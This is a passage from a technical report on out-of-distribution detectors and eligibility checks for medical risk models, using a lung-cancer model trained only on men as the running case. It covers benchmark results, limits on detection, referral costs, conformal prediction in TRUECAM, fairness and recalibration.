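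The familiar test scans came from 140 patients with lung cancer. Two foreign sets were near-OOD, meaning they showed a different disease in the same part of the body. One contained chest scans of patients with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and the other contained chest scans of patients who had tested negative for covid-19. Two far-OOD sets contained abdominal scans, one of kidney cancer and the other of healthy pancreases. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained a separate forest on examples from each of these four foreign sets and averaged the forests' scores, which they recommend when nobody knows what kind of foreign scan will arrive. They kept two further sets, of covid-19 and breast cancer, out of training. The table compares the averaged score's AUROC for OOD detection with the AUROCs of other scores computed from the same outlining program.

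| Foreign scans | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.937 |
| Covid-negative | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.845 | 0.928 |
| Kidney cancer | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Covid-19 (not in training) | 0.894 | 0.895 | 0.712 | 0.947 |
| Breast cancer (not in training) | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.973 |

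Mahalanobis distance used the same features as RF-Deep but no foreign examples. It was nearly perfect on the abdominal scans but was the worst method on three of the four chest sets, so RF-Deep's advantage on those three sets seems to come from the foreign examples and the forest. The features also mattered, since a forest trained on the same examples with standard measurements of the marked area, instead of the network's features, reached only 0.887 for embolism.

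The two sets kept out of training are the best evidence that RF-Deep can recognise foreign scans of a kind it did not learn from. But the detector may have responded partly to sex, scanner or hospital rather than only to the disease, because nearly all breast-cancer patients are women and the scans came from a different source than the lung-cancer scans. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left one of the original sets out of training, the AUROC was 0.912 for embolism and 0.910 for the covid-negative scans, both lower than when training included examples of that set.

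A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still make many errors. With a forest trained specifically on embolism scans, RF-Deep missed 15.2% of them when it accepted 95% of lung-cancer scans. For the covid-negative set, the figure was 25.5%. These are miss rates under the main text's definition, but an appendix reverses the class labels, which would make them false alarm rates at a setting that catches 95% of the foreign scans.

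Errors were most common when the program had marked only a small volume of the scan. When that volume was below about 4.3 cubic centimetres, the averaged forests misclassified 69% of the embolism scans and 54% of the covid-negative ones, but none of the abdominal scans. The way a scanner turns its raw measurements into an image also affected the results. A forest trained without lung-cancer scans made with a particular type of image processing wrongly flagged up to 43% of such scans.

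Sometimes the program marks no tumour, so RF-Deep has nothing to cut out. This happened in about a third of the abdominal and covid-negative scans and a tenth of the embolism scans, but in fewer than 3% of the lung-cancer scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan therefore tried giving every such scan the highest possible novelty score. This raised the AUROC for the covid-negative set from 0.928 to 0.950, but it also flagged those few lung-cancer patients.

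RF-Deep's AUROC averaged above 0.90 when it was trained on only 20 lung-cancer scans and 20 foreign ones. A hospital with the men-only model could try the same method with women's scans as the foreign examples. It would not have to wait to see who developed cancer, because the training labels only mark which scans are foreign. The hospital might need many more than 20 women's scans, since nobody has shown that a difference in sex can be learned from as few scans as a difference in disease.

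## Whether detectors notice a patient of the missing sex

A hospital with a men-only model may have no women's records to train a detector on, so the detector has to flag women using men's data alone. Two research groups tested this on intensive-care records, in 2020 and 2023. The detectors did not reliably separate the missing sex from the one in the training data in either test.

### Two tests on intensive-care records

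In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues removed one group of patients at a time from the training data, retrained their models, and checked whether the novelty scores separated the missing group from ordinary test patients. The groups included men, women, newborns, Black patients, white patients, planned admissions and emergency admissions. The models' 588 features came from 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Sex was not an input, so a detector could recognise women only by their measurements.

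The detectors failed on every group except newborns, who appeared only in the Boston data. Even the density model and the autoencoder, which had passed the corruption test, failed. In Boston, about 31% of features differed significantly between women and the other patients, compared with 70% for newborns. The number of differing features can't fully explain the results, because planned admissions in the data from many hospitals differed on 81% of features and the detectors still failed.

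The detectors' failure to notice women may have done little harm. In the data from many hospitals, most models trained without women ranked them by risk of death with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 when the same kinds of model were trained and tested on everyone. However, AUROC does not measure whether the predicted percentages are accurate. Results were worse for emergency admissions. Most Boston models trained without these patients had an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.75 for predicting their deaths, and the novelty scores were barely better than guessing at identifying them.

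In 2023, Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a larger test on 54,826 patients from many American hospitals and 18,180 from a newer edition of the Boston data. They compared seven detectors that use only the patient's record and 17 that also use a mortality model. They tried each of the 17 with three kinds of neural network, which makes 58 combinations, counting the first seven detectors. In the test on sex, they trained on women and treated men as OOD, the reverse of the men-only example. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for OOD detection among the 58.

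| Training patients | OOD patients | Many hospitals | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 0.43–0.55 | 0.46–0.52 |
| Over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.44–0.52 | 0.47–0.57 |
| One dataset | The other dataset | 0.39–1.00 | 0.08–1.00 |

The choice of detector mattered a great deal when the OOD patients came from the other dataset (far-OOD). Five of the seven record-only detectors scored above 0.95 on each dataset, though not the same five. Model confidence with the simplest network scored 0.13 on the Boston data, which means the network was usually more confident about patients from the other dataset than about the Boston patients.

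Ulmer and colleagues withheld each sex from the training data in turn, and none of the detectors reliably distinguished patients of the missing sex from those of the other. With every detector, a threshold that put 95% of one sex on one side also put at least 93% of the other sex there. The detectors failed whichever sex was withheld, so training on women instead of men probably made little difference.

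The result for age is more surprising, because age was one of the inputs. Rejecting everyone aged 70 or younger would have caught every OOD patient with no false alarms, but the best detector reached only 0.57.

### How ordinary measurements hide an unusual one

The number of features is part of the explanation. In the earlier two-feature example, the Mahalanobis distance only just flagged a woman with small lungs. Adding eight features on which women do not differ from men cut her chance of being flagged to about 14%. The table extends that calculation to more such features, keeping the false alarm rate at 5%.

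| Number of features | Her expected squared distance | Threshold | Chance of flagging her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.06 | 5.99 | 100% |
| 10 | 14 | 18.3 | 14% |
| 100 | 104 | 124 | 8% |
| 590 | 594 | 648 | 6% |

With 100 features, the detector is only slightly more likely to flag the woman than to flag an ordinary man. Her lung volume would have to be about 2.4 litres, more than five standard deviations below the men's average, for her to have a 50% chance of being flagged.

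The last row is close to the real test, in which Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed six statistics over seven stretches of time for each measurement. For the patients from many hospitals, 14 measurements gave 588 features, plus sex, age, ethnicity, height and weight. Height differs between the sexes by almost two standard deviations in the UK Biobank example. But if one of 590 independent features differs by that much and the rest do not differ, the distance separates the sexes with an AUROC of only 0.53.

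Many small differences do not help much either. In a dataset as large as the Boston one, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations is statistically significant. Suppose half of the 588 features differ between men and women by 0.1 standard deviations. Together they add about 3 to a squared distance that averages 588 and typically varies by 34, which gives an AUROC of 0.52. A classifier trained on both sexes could take the direction of each difference into account and reach 0.89 if the features were independent. The records may therefore contain enough information to recognise a woman, but data on men alone do not show which combination of features to use.

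Lu and Ishwaran designed a detector to reduce this dilution. It starts with a random forest trained to predict the outcome. Each path through a tree is a rule with a set of conditions, such as "over 60 and more than 30 pack-years". The method removes the conditions on one variable at a time, and keeps the variable if the patients who fit the loosened rule have different outcomes from those who fit the original. It then measures the new patient's distance from similar training patients using only the variables it kept.

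For the men-only model, this could discard dozens of irrelevant blood tests and make a small lung volume stand out, provided lung volume helps predict cancer in men. But it could not select sex, because a tree cannot split patients on a column where everyone has the same value.

### A sex column that never varies

The Mahalanobis distance can't use a recorded sex column as it stands, even though the column separates the woman from every man in the training data. Every man has the value 1 and she has 0, so the column's variance in the training data is zero. The distance divides each squared difference by the feature's variance, so her squared distance would include 1 divided by 0. Developers therefore have to treat the column in some special way before the detector can run.

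The table adds a sex column to the 100-feature example. Men score zero on it under every treatment, so the threshold stays at 124.

| Treatment of the sex column | Added to a woman's squared distance | Chance of flagging her |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0 | 8% |
| Set its variance to 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Add 0.1 to its variance | 10 | 22% |
| Add 0.001 to its variance | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Developers may choose among these treatments for reasons unrelated to sex. Dropping constant columns is a routine cleanup step, but it leaves the detector with no direct information about sex. Adding a small number to a variance, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, can make the detector flag every woman.

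Other detectors have a similar problem. In a nearest-neighbour detector, a woman differs from every training patient by 1 in the sex column, which adds only 1 to a squared distance summed over all the features. An autoencoder trained on men learns to output "male" for everybody, so its squared error for her also rises by about 1. In both cases, ordinary variation in a hundred other features can hide the increase.

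Azizmalayeri and colleagues list sex among the inputs for both of their datasets. A detector that gave sex enough weight would have separated men from women perfectly, so the near-chance results imply that sex was either left out of that test or had almost no influence on the scores.

A few training records marked female can also change the outcome. If a share p of the records are marked female, the sex column adds (1 − p)/p to a woman's squared distance. That is 999 when the share is 0.1%, 99 at 1%, and 9 at 10%. Miscoding one man in a thousand as a woman would have about the same effect as adding 0.001 to the column's variance.

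In their Amsterdam guidelines for evaluating detectors, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend a test that would show whether a detector misses patients of the absent sex. Developers split the data by one feature, train the detector on one group, and score the patients in the other. They then use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the inputs, to see how much that feature contributed. A quicker check is to copy a man's record, change only the sex field, and see whether the copy's novelty score crosses the threshold.

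### What an eligibility check catches and what it misses

An eligibility check avoids these complications. A rule that accepts only men aged 40 to 80, for example, rejects every woman whose sex is correctly recorded, however many other features her record contains. It rejects a man in that age range only if his record contains an error. If the sex field is blank, the software should reject the case or prompt for the patient's sex, because filling in the most common value would record every such patient as a man.

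The rule should state how many training patients a group needs. If software accepts every value that appears in the training data, one woman among 10,000 men would make all women eligible. Applying the rule also requires knowing who was in the training data, which may be difficult when a hospital buys a model from a company that does not publish this.

Some differences are beyond any such rule:

- An unrecorded trait, such as years of exposure to indoor coal smoke, gives the rule nothing to check.
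- A combination of values can be unfamiliar even if each value is allowed. A 41-year-old man with 80 pack-years is within both ranges, but he would have had to smoke more than three packs a day since he was 16.
- A new scanner or a change in its settings can alter the images while the patient's details stay within the rules. The hospital can list approved scanners, but only if the image files identify them and somebody expects the difference to matter.

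A detector may help with these cases. The Mahalanobis distance can flag the 41-year-old because it accounts for how age and smoking vary together. Zadorozhny and colleagues give a real example of an unrecorded trait. They trained detectors on 56 features of intensive-care patients who met their study's entry criteria, then scored patients on ventilators. Most of the detectors gave these patients higher novelty scores, even though no feature recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator.

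They also tested patients with covid-19, a disease nobody could have named in a rule written before 2020. Three detectors had an AUROC above 0.70. A fourth, a density model called a normalizing flow, exceeded 0.90, although there were only 130 confirmed and 140 suspected cases. These groups were probably easier to detect than a missing sex because severe illness greatly changes many measurements.

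The best detector in one hospital may fail in another, so Zadorozhny and colleagues advise developers to compare detectors on the data they will use. In one of Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests, the training patients had all started their stay in a heart unit, and patients who started in other units were treated as OOD. The normalizing flow had an AUROC of 0.32, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the autoencoder reached 0.79.

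Their guidelines describe three kinds of test group: patients outside fixed criteria such as age, patients outside criteria that can change during a stay, and patients with a new or rare disease. Developers can build these groups from records the study excluded or by withholding patients from training. The Amsterdam experiments covered treatment, time before discharge, destination after discharge and covid-19, but did not withhold one sex.

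According to the guidelines, a detector may also flag patients with the very outcome the model is meant to predict, if that outcome was rare in the training data. If 2% of the men in a lung-cancer dataset developed the disease, those men's records might look unusual for that reason alone. The hospital would then withhold predictions for some of the men at highest risk. Developers can check for this by comparing the detector's false alarm rates for men who developed cancer and men who did not.

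The evidence is less encouraging for scanner differences. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped scans by scanner settings and tested detectors on four cancer-survival prediction tasks. They found that mainstream detectors, which were designed for classification, can fail on such tasks. A hospital may therefore need both an eligibility check and a detector, but the detector may not catch everything the check misses.

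### Whether image detectors respond to sex

A detector trained only on men's images may not give women's images high scores, even though CT scans and X-rays contain more signs of sex than a list of blood tests and networks can be trained to recognise sex from them.

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is the closest medical-image benchmark, but it did not test whether detectors notice a patient of the missing sex. It divides unfamiliar images into three categories: images unrelated to the task, such as a hand X-ray given to a chest model; badly prepared images, such as a chest X-ray taken from the wrong side; and correctly taken images of a kind missing from the training data because of how developers selected the patients. A woman's scan would belong in the third category.

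Many detectors handled the first two categories well. To test the third on chest X-rays, Cao and colleagues trained on ten conditions and held out four: enlarged heart, nodule, mass and pneumothorax. Across repeated trials, no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing, even though the detectors could learn from one of the held-out conditions before being tested on the other three. This is a poor sign for detecting women's scans, though sex may be easier to detect than a new disease because it affects the whole chest, while a disease may alter only a small part of the image.

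The more recent benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) evaluated 24 detectors on tissue slides, endoscopy images and MRI scans, and still found that they detected certain kinds of shift poorly.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes in sex mix could be detected in batches of chest X-rays, rather than in single patients. They varied the share of women in batches of 100 to 1,000 X-rays and compared each batch with 2,000 reference images. One test, which compared the distributions of a pneumonia model's predictions on the two sets, detected fewer than 5% of the changes. That is about the false-alarm rate expected from a statistical test at the usual 5% level when nothing has changed.

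Another test compared features of the images themselves, and most versions did substantially better. The results depended on which network produced the features. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend networks trained without disease labels, because a network trained to diagnose pneumonia may discard details irrelevant to pneumonia.

It is much easier to detect a difference in a batch of patients than in a single patient. If a feature differs by 0.3 standard deviations between women and men, one woman's value says almost nothing about whether she differs from the men in the training data, but the average over 100 women would lie three standard errors from the men's average. A hospital could therefore use a batch test to detect the change in its patients once about a hundred women had arrived, but the test could not protect the first of those women.

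Some evidence suggests that scores for single images can vary with sex. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compared programs that look for lesions by measuring how far a brain scan departs from healthy ones. Every program gave men's brains higher anomaly scores on average than women's, and the programs tended to mark more anomalies in older people. A difference in average scores can be statistically significant even when no threshold could separate the sexes.

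For a lesion detector, this sensitivity to sex is an error, because a healthy man's brain should not count as abnormal. The best-performing programs were among the least biased. Improving a lesion detector may therefore remove the sensitivity to sex that a hospital with a men-only model would want.

If scans lack a sex field, the hospital could train a separate network to predict the patient's sex and apply the eligibility check to the prediction. Training this network would require scans from women, but not their later outcomes.

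### Newer detectors for patient records

Detection methods for patient records have changed since the two intensive-care tests, but no published study appears to have repeated the test on sex with the newest methods. In a July 2026 doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri still concludes that current methods detect obvious OOD cases but struggle with subtler shifts. This conclusion comes from a medical-records benchmark that appears to be the 2023 one, so it is not independent confirmation.

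Researchers also still use older detectors for new purposes. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder to sort another hospital's patients by how similar they are to the original data, then test the prediction model separately on similar and dissimilar patients. If the autoencoder cannot distinguish women from men, it would put many women in the similar group, where a good average result could hide poor predictions for them.

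The newest work concerns tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, which take a table of labelled cases along with each new case and predict without further training. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect cases of an unknown class when every test case comes from a new source, such as a new seller in an online marketplace.

On a table of hand gestures, confidence did poorly at detecting an unknown gesture, with an AUROC of 0.18. Distance did better, with 0.87, but it also gave high scores to familiar gestures from new sources. Many earlier tests had hidden this problem by splitting the data at random, so the same sources appeared in both the table and the test. When Wu and colleagues replaced the familiar sources with new ones, the AUROC of eight detectors fell by 0.05 to 0.16.

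Their solution, CCD, removes some sources from the table, scores them as if they were new, and uses those scores as the standard for a harmless new source. It beat 16 other detectors across 14 tables. For the men-only model, the sources could be hospitals, and CCD might then avoid flagging every man from a new hospital. But it would not show how women's records differ from men's, because every hospital removed would contribute only men.

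CCD is also meant to accept new sources and reject new classes, whereas the hospital needs to detect new kinds of patients. A woman's possible outcomes are the same as a man's, developing lung cancer or not, so even a perfect detector of unknown classes would accept her.

### Limits that apply to every detector

Better methods could improve on these results, but no detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar case. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite a 2021 argument for this by Zhang and colleagues. In a simple version of the argument, a detector has a false alarm rate of 5%, so it accepts 95% of men. Another population could have records that all look like those of the accepted men but a different risk of cancer. The detector would flag none of them, and the only way to rule out such a population is to flag everyone.

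A hospital does not need to detect every imaginable population, only those it is likely to meet. Even then, overlap sets a limit. Let p(x) be the density of a record x among men and q(x) its density among women. For any detector,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ½ × ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The right-hand side is 0 if the two groups have identical records and 1 if their records never overlap.

Height falls between the two, with a limit of 0.65 given the UK Biobank averages and the standard deviation of 7 cm used earlier. A detector reaches this limit by flagging everyone shorter than 169 cm, which includes about 82.5% of women and 17.5% of men. If the hospital accepts only 5% false alarms, the cut-off falls to 164 cm and the detector flags 59% of women. No detector that uses only height can do better at that false alarm rate, even if its developers have the heights of millions of women.

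Adding inputs can raise the limit if women differ from men on them. A correctly recorded sex field raises it to 1, and the eligibility check achieves this with a single comparison. If the detector receives only age and smoking history, and women have the same mix of both as men, the limit is zero. A detector that falsely flags 5% of men would then also flag 5% of women.

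## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding what happens to flagged patients

A hospital with a detector has to choose the novelty score above which it withholds a prediction. If the threshold is too low, the hospital refers many men unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the hospital fails to flag unfamiliar patients. The right threshold depends on how serious each mistake is and how many unfamiliar patients arrive.

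### When a referral costs less than a prediction

Suppose the hospital can measure missed cancers, needless biopsies and staff time on one scale. Using the model on an ordinary patient costs 2 on average, because the model is sometimes wrong about men too. Using it on an OOD patient costs 20. Referring anyone costs 5, which includes the clinician's own errors. If π is the chance that a patient is OOD, the expected loss from using the model is

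20π + 2(1 − π) = 2 + 18π

Referral is the better choice when this exceeds 5, meaning π is above 3/18, or one in six. The hospital should therefore refer some patients who are probably ordinary. Referring an ordinary patient adds 3 to the loss (5 instead of 2), while missing an OOD patient adds 15 (20 instead of 5), so catching one OOD patient offsets five needless referrals.

The 20 is the least certain of these numbers. If the true figure were 8, the hospital should refer only when π is above one half, and if it were 5 or less, unfamiliarity would never justify a referral.

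For a woman whose record states her sex, π is 1 and an eligibility check is enough. For other unfamiliar patients, the hospital has to work out π from the novelty score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is OOD are the odds before seeing the score, multiplied by how many times as common that score is among OOD patients as among ordinary ones. If 5% of patients are OOD, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Referral is justified only if the chance is at least one in six, or odds of 1 to 5, so the score must be at least 3.8 times as common among OOD patients.

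A hospital with only men's records cannot calculate that ratio. Developers can still set the false alarm rate without data from OOD patients. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues sorted another hospital's patients by similarity, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the original patients' scores. This threshold flags about 10% of ordinary patients but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones it will catch.

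Assigning penalties to mistakes can also help to compare detectors. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) describes a Google system that recognises 26 common skin conditions and tries to abstain on rare ones. The paper sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 for abstaining on a common condition. If the system never confused two common conditions, these penalties would favour abstaining once the chance of a rare condition passed one in three. The scheme measures users' trust in the system and gives no penalty for correct abstentions, but a hospital also has to pay for the referrals they lead to.

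### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 50 of them are OOD. A strong detector catches 95% of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. That gives about 47.5 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones, so half the alarms are correct.

When men were missing from the training data, the best of the 58 combinations in the 2023 intensive-care benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.55 for OOD detection. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, their means are 0.18 standard deviations apart at that AUROC. To catch 95% of OOD patients, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, which is 1.47 below the mean for ordinary patients. About 93% of ordinary patients score above that threshold. Such a detector would refer 930 of the 1,000 patients, and about 5% of its alarms would be right, the same as if the hospital had picked patients at random.

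The table applies the invented costs to both detectors. The right-hand columns show the case where half of the 1,000 patients are women and the training data included only men.

| Policy | Referred, 50 OOD | Total loss | Referred, 500 OOD | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model for everyone | 0 | 2,900 | 0 | 11,000 |
| Strong detector | 95 | 2,330 | 500 | 3,950 |
| Weak detector set to catch 95% | 930 | 4,830 | 939 | 5,270 |
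| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Perfect eligibility check | 50 | 2,150 | 500 | 3,500 |

With 500 women, the weak detector refers nearly everyone and does slightly worse than referring all 1,000 patients without a detector. About half of its alarms are now correct, but only because half of the patients are OOD. The share of correct alarms is therefore of little use for judging a detector unless the proportion of OOD patients is known.

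Raising the weak detector's threshold does not make it worth using. With 50 OOD patients and a false alarm rate of 5%, it catches about four of them, and the total loss is 2,990, more than with no detector. A patient's score would have to be 7.6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary patients to justify a referral, so the hospital's best policy is to ignore this detector.

Detectors between these extremes also raise many false alarms when set to catch most unfamiliar cases. The skin system had an AUROC of 0.794 for detecting rare conditions, even though its training included examples of other rare conditions. On the same normal-curve assumption, catching 95% of the rare cases would mean wrongly flagging about 69% of the common ones.

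### Whether flagged patients get worse predictions

The arithmetic assumes that the model does more harm to unfamiliar patients than to ordinary ones. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* tested this with records of 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals. The researchers predicted who would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They trained one model at each hospital and another on pooled data from two of them, Maasstad and OLVG. They then compared the models' accuracy at different novelty scores from a detector trained on the same pooled data.

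The pooled model's AUROC for predicting these outcomes stayed fairly stable over most of the range. The model from the third hospital, an academic centre in Amsterdam, got steadily worse as the scores rose, even though it had been trained on that hospital's own patients. The scores may therefore have partly identified patients who are hard for any model to predict. The decline above the 99th percentile was similar for every model. A threshold at that percentile would flag only about ten ordinary patients in 1,000, but it might miss most patients with milder differences.

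The study also includes a real case of a missing group. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so its model was trained without any such patients. On OLVG's heart-surgery patients, Maasstad's model had an AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.716 for OLVG's own model. The average predicted risks followed a different pattern.

| Model | Heart surgery in training data | Predicted at OLVG (actual 4.3%) | Predicted at the academic centre (actual 2.2%) |
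|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | None | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| OLVG | About half of patients | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OLVG model was trained on thousands of heart-surgery patients, but at the academic centre it overestimated the risk almost fourfold, the largest error among the models. The researchers suggest differences in surgical technique and discharge routines as possible reasons. They had deliberately left the models uncalibrated, so a hospital could have reduced these errors by calibrating the models before use. Still, a novelty score may miss this type of error because the patients resemble those in the training data.

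Azizmalayeri and colleagues found a clearer link in 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model on patients from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on patients from the fifth, and repeated this with each hospital as the test site. The predictions were markedly worse for the flagged patients every time. At one hospital, the error rose gradually with the novelty score, then jumped in the most unfamiliar tenth of patients.

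Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. It can be higher for flagged patients simply because they are sicker. Even when the predicted risks are correct, the expected Brier score is 0.029 for patients with a 3% risk and 0.074 for patients with an 8% risk. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found differences in AUROC, so sicker patients probably don't explain the whole gap.

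Azizmalayeri's 2026 thesis reports worse predictions for OOD patients in two more uses, intensive-care benchmarking and predicting falls. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* explains that benchmarking divides the number of deaths in a unit by the number a risk model predicts. Suppose a unit has 40 deaths among familiar patients and 20 among unfamiliar ones, and the model predicted 40 in each group. The ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, and the unit looks excellent only because the model overestimated the risk of its unfamiliar patients.

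### TRUECAM and the guarantee that a shift breaks

TRUECAM, the system for lung-tissue slides mentioned earlier, combines a check for unfamiliar inputs with a limit on the model's error rate. Researchers at Vanderbilt and in Hong Kong published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. It wraps around a model that classifies slides of lung tumours as adenocarcinoma or squamous-cell carcinoma. The limit comes from conformal prediction, which builds its lists of possible diagnoses as follows:

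1. Developers set aside cases with known answers that the model did not learn from. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each case, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the true answer from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
3. To be right 95% of the time, they sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new case, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

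A slide with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one answer. A slide with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both answers, which amounts to abstaining, and a pathologist decides. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could equally well have been any of the 99. The new case's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 95. If the 99 cases are all men and the new patient is a woman, her result may be more likely to fall in the last five places, and we can't tell from the men's data how much more likely.

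The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If women are 5% of the patients, a system can reach 95% overall by being right for 96% of men and only 76% of women. The guarantee is even weaker for a rare disease. If 2% of patients will develop lung cancer, a system that answers "no cancer" for everyone is right 98% of the time and misses every case. Developers of a risk model would need to set a separate cut-off for the patients who did develop cancer.

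To test what a shift does, the TRUECAM researchers mixed lung slides with an equal number of slides of other cancers, such as bladder cancer. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, the 2025 preprint on the system, reports that the share of correct lists fell from the intended 0.95 to 0.478. Most of that fall was inevitable because neither answer is right for a bladder tumour. Half of the slides therefore counted as errors whatever the system did, and 95% of the other half is 47.5% of the total. The fall would probably be smaller for women assessed by a model trained only on men, because one of the answers is right for each of them.

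TRUECAM restores the guarantee by first removing unfamiliar slides. Its network is designed to keep unlike slides far apart by preserving the distances between inputs. In the version based on an older image network, however, the best novelty score was simply low confidence, averaged over small tiles of the slide. When set to catch 99% of the other cancers, this score wrongly flagged 39% of the lung slides. If 50 of 1,000 slides were unfamiliar, only about 12% of the flagged slides would actually be unfamiliar. A further step lengthens the lists to allow for unfamiliar slides that the check misses, so the system abstains more often as their share grows.

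On familiar slides, with a 95% target, the system abstained on about 15 patients and cut the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than four. On slides from a separate American collection, its diagnoses were more accurate for the slides it didn't flag than for the full set. Vanderbilt Health reports that the researchers also tested it on slides from a Hong Kong hospital.

These tests do not show how TRUECAM would handle patients of a sex missing from its training data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a design that could show this. Its system for predicting deaths in intensive care is trained, calibrated and tested on patients from different care units. A hospital with women's records could calibrate on men, test on women, and count how often the guarantee failed.

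### What happens to the flagged woman

A flag helps the woman only if someone acts on it. The software should display "No estimate because this model was trained only on men", since a clinician could mistake a blank field or a zero for low risk. It should also send her case to a named person and set a deadline for that person's decision.

The quickest alternative is often another risk model. OWL and HUNT, for example, use sex as an input, and software could immediately calculate a flagged woman's risk with one of them if the hospital has checked it on local women. A clinician can also ask about exposures missing from her record, such as indoor coal smoke. If she has a symptom such as coughing up blood, she needs a diagnostic scan regardless of her predicted risk.

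If the clinician is still worried, a CT scan is a better choice than a chest X-ray, because many of the Leeds patients with lung cancer had a first X-ray that raised no concern. However, a scan can reveal harmless nodules that lead to more tests.

A flagged woman's wait depends on how many other patients the hospital refers. Suppose the hospital assesses 200 patients a week and a clinic can review 20 referrals a week. With the strong detector and 5% OOD patients, 19 people a week need a review and the clinic keeps up. If half the patients are women, 100 people a week need a review and the queue grows by 80 a week. After four weeks, 320 people are waiting, and the clinic would need 16 weeks to review them all.

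The referral cost of 5 therefore rises as the queue grows, so a detector is most useful where few patients are unfamiliar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their heart-valve results. They would use the model with a detector at the two hospitals with few unfamiliar patients, but at the three where a substantial share were unfamiliar, they would ideally adapt the model to those patients.

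### Whether refusing all women is fair

A rule that refuses every woman denies women a tool that men can use, because earlier researchers left women out. With the invented losses, women are still better off with refusal, since their expected loss is 5 with a referral and 20 with the model, but they remain worse off than men, whose expected loss is 2. If the model works equally well for women, refusal raises each woman's expected loss from 2 to 5.

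This objection is strong against a permanent refusal but weak against a temporary one with a good alternative. A hospital that withholds predictions for women indefinitely never learns whether it needed to. It can avoid this by setting a review date and recording what happens to the women it refers, which is the data the model lacks. The software can also calculate and store the model's prediction for each woman without showing it to her doctor, so that researchers can later compare it with her outcome.

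A detector that abstains case by case can widen the accuracy gap between groups, even though it may look fairer than a blanket rule. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, and the software withholds low-confidence predictions. It withholds 20 predictions for men, eight of them wrong, and 30 for women, five of them wrong. The predictions that doctors still see are right for 97.5% of the men (78 of 80) and 79% of the women (55 of 70). The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 19, and the software has also referred more women than men. This happens when the model's errors about women are made with high confidence, as in the invented regression.

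TRUECAM had the opposite effect. The average length of its answer lists reflects how often the system could not decide. With a 90% target, the gap between the sexes in this length was 51.6% smaller than with the original network on one collection of slides and 73.0% smaller on another. Both sexes were in the data, so this result is encouraging about abstention in general but is little evidence about a sex missing from training. A hospital can find out which effect its own system has by reporting referrals and errors separately for men and women.

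### Lasting repairs

Every lasting fix needs records of women with known outcomes. Their most basic use is to validate the model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Averaging the errors across all women can mislead, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, designed an audit that avoids this. They group patients who are similar in the features that predict the outcome, then compare the average prediction error of, say, men and women within each group. This separates two problems. If women are concentrated in a group where the model is wrong about everybody, correcting that group helps both sexes. If the model is wrong about women but right about similar men, it needs a correction specific to women.

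They applied the audit to APACHE IVa, a widely used score for predicting death in intensive care. In one low-risk group, the predicted death rate was more than twice the actual rate. That group contained half of the audited stays with an APACHE prediction, so a detector that looks for rare records would probably have missed the problem.

The audit compares men and women in a group only if the group includes at least 100 patients of each sex, with at least ten expected cases in each. It calculates expected cases from the model's predictions. If the men-only model gives never-smoking women a risk of 0.67%, the audit needs about 1,500 of them to reach ten expected cases. At a true risk of 2%, about 30 of those women would develop cancer, enough to narrow the estimated risk to roughly 1.4% to 2.8%.

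Recalibration is the cheapest correction. It keeps the model and adjusts its output with two numbers, estimated from women's outcomes:

new log-odds = α + β × old log-odds

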